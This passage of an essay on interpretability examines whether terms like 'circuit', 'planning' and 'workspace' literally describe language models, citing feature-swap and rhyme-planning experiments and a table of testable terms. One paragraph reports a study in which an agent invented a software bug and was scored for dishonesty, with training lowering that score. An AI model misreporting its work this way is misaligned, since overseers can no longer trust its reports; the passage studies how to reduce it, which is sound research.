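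Defenders of human categories reply that if the categories did not fit, swapping one for another inside the model should have no effect or produce nonsense. But when "spider" was swapped for "ant", the model gave the number of legs on an ant. The evidence for planning in poems also comes from two tools that agree, attribution graphs used on an older model and the lens used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a couplet by Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed the last word of the second line, "fight", before the model had written any of that line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" at every position in the text, the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

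The workspace comparison also led to a new way of training. If the model reasons with things it could say, training it to say something when asked might change how it behaves when nobody asks. The researchers added a question to 10,000 unfinished tasks asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the answers. They then tested it without the question. On 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

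Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score back to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score. On a second test, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing directions for such words raised it only to 0.23. This is a success for the workspace comparison, because the comparison suggested the experiment before anyone knew the result. But training a model on thoughtful prose about honesty might make it more honest whether or not it has a workspace, and the experiment doesn't fully rule this out.

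The critics' better argument is that nobody knows how much of the network human categories cover. The stronger claim, that these categories don't fit at all, is probably wrong. Attribution graphs were informative for about a quarter of prompts, and the exchanges worked on most of the two-step questions. But the researchers chose those questions because the intermediate step has a name, so we can infer little from the success rate about computations with unnamed steps.

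### Which terms researchers can now test

Some of the borrowed words now refer to things that researchers can measure and get wrong. Others mainly tell them where to look.

| Term | What researchers can check | How far it has become literal |
|---|---|---|
| circuit | whether changing a connection or feature has the effect that the diagram predicts | literal where someone has done this |
| feature | whether a pattern keeps its meaning on new texts and affects the answer | testable case by case, but with no agreed definition |
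| planning | whether activity for a later word changes the words before it | literal in this narrow sense |
| broadcast | whether one exchange changes the answers to many kinds of question | testable, with mixed results |
| ignition | whether a mixed input suddenly resolves into one interpretation | testable, but the likeness to the brain is partial |
| workspace | whether reasoning depends on the J-space and routine work does not | partly literal, without the brain's loops or separate specialists |
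| cell, organism, microscope | nothing in particular | suggestive |
| annoyance or self-monitoring | whether a word such as "damn" appears | suggestive until someone shows what causes it |

"Planning" can describe a network literally if the word is given a narrower meaning. When researchers use it for activity that represents a later word and affects the earlier ones, they are describing something they have observed. A person who plans a poem may also want to finish it and know that she is planning. The experiments don't test whether the network has that desire or awareness, but a reader may still assume it does.

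The biology metaphor can't be tested the way the circuit metaphor can, because almost any complicated finding would fit it. It is still useful as advice to examine a model with as few assumptions as possible, which is what Lindsey and colleagues wanted to do. An engineer who expected the addition method taught in school might not have looked for any other.

Researchers could have thought of some of the workspace experiments without the metaphor. Other researchers had already used an older version of the lens, and no theory of consciousness, to find the unstated step in a two-step question and change the answer by altering that step. A literal description, such as "a few directions that many later layers use", would have been enough to suggest the experiment with the spider and the ant, but it would not so readily have suggested that the model might call a passage French and still continue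 it in Spanish.
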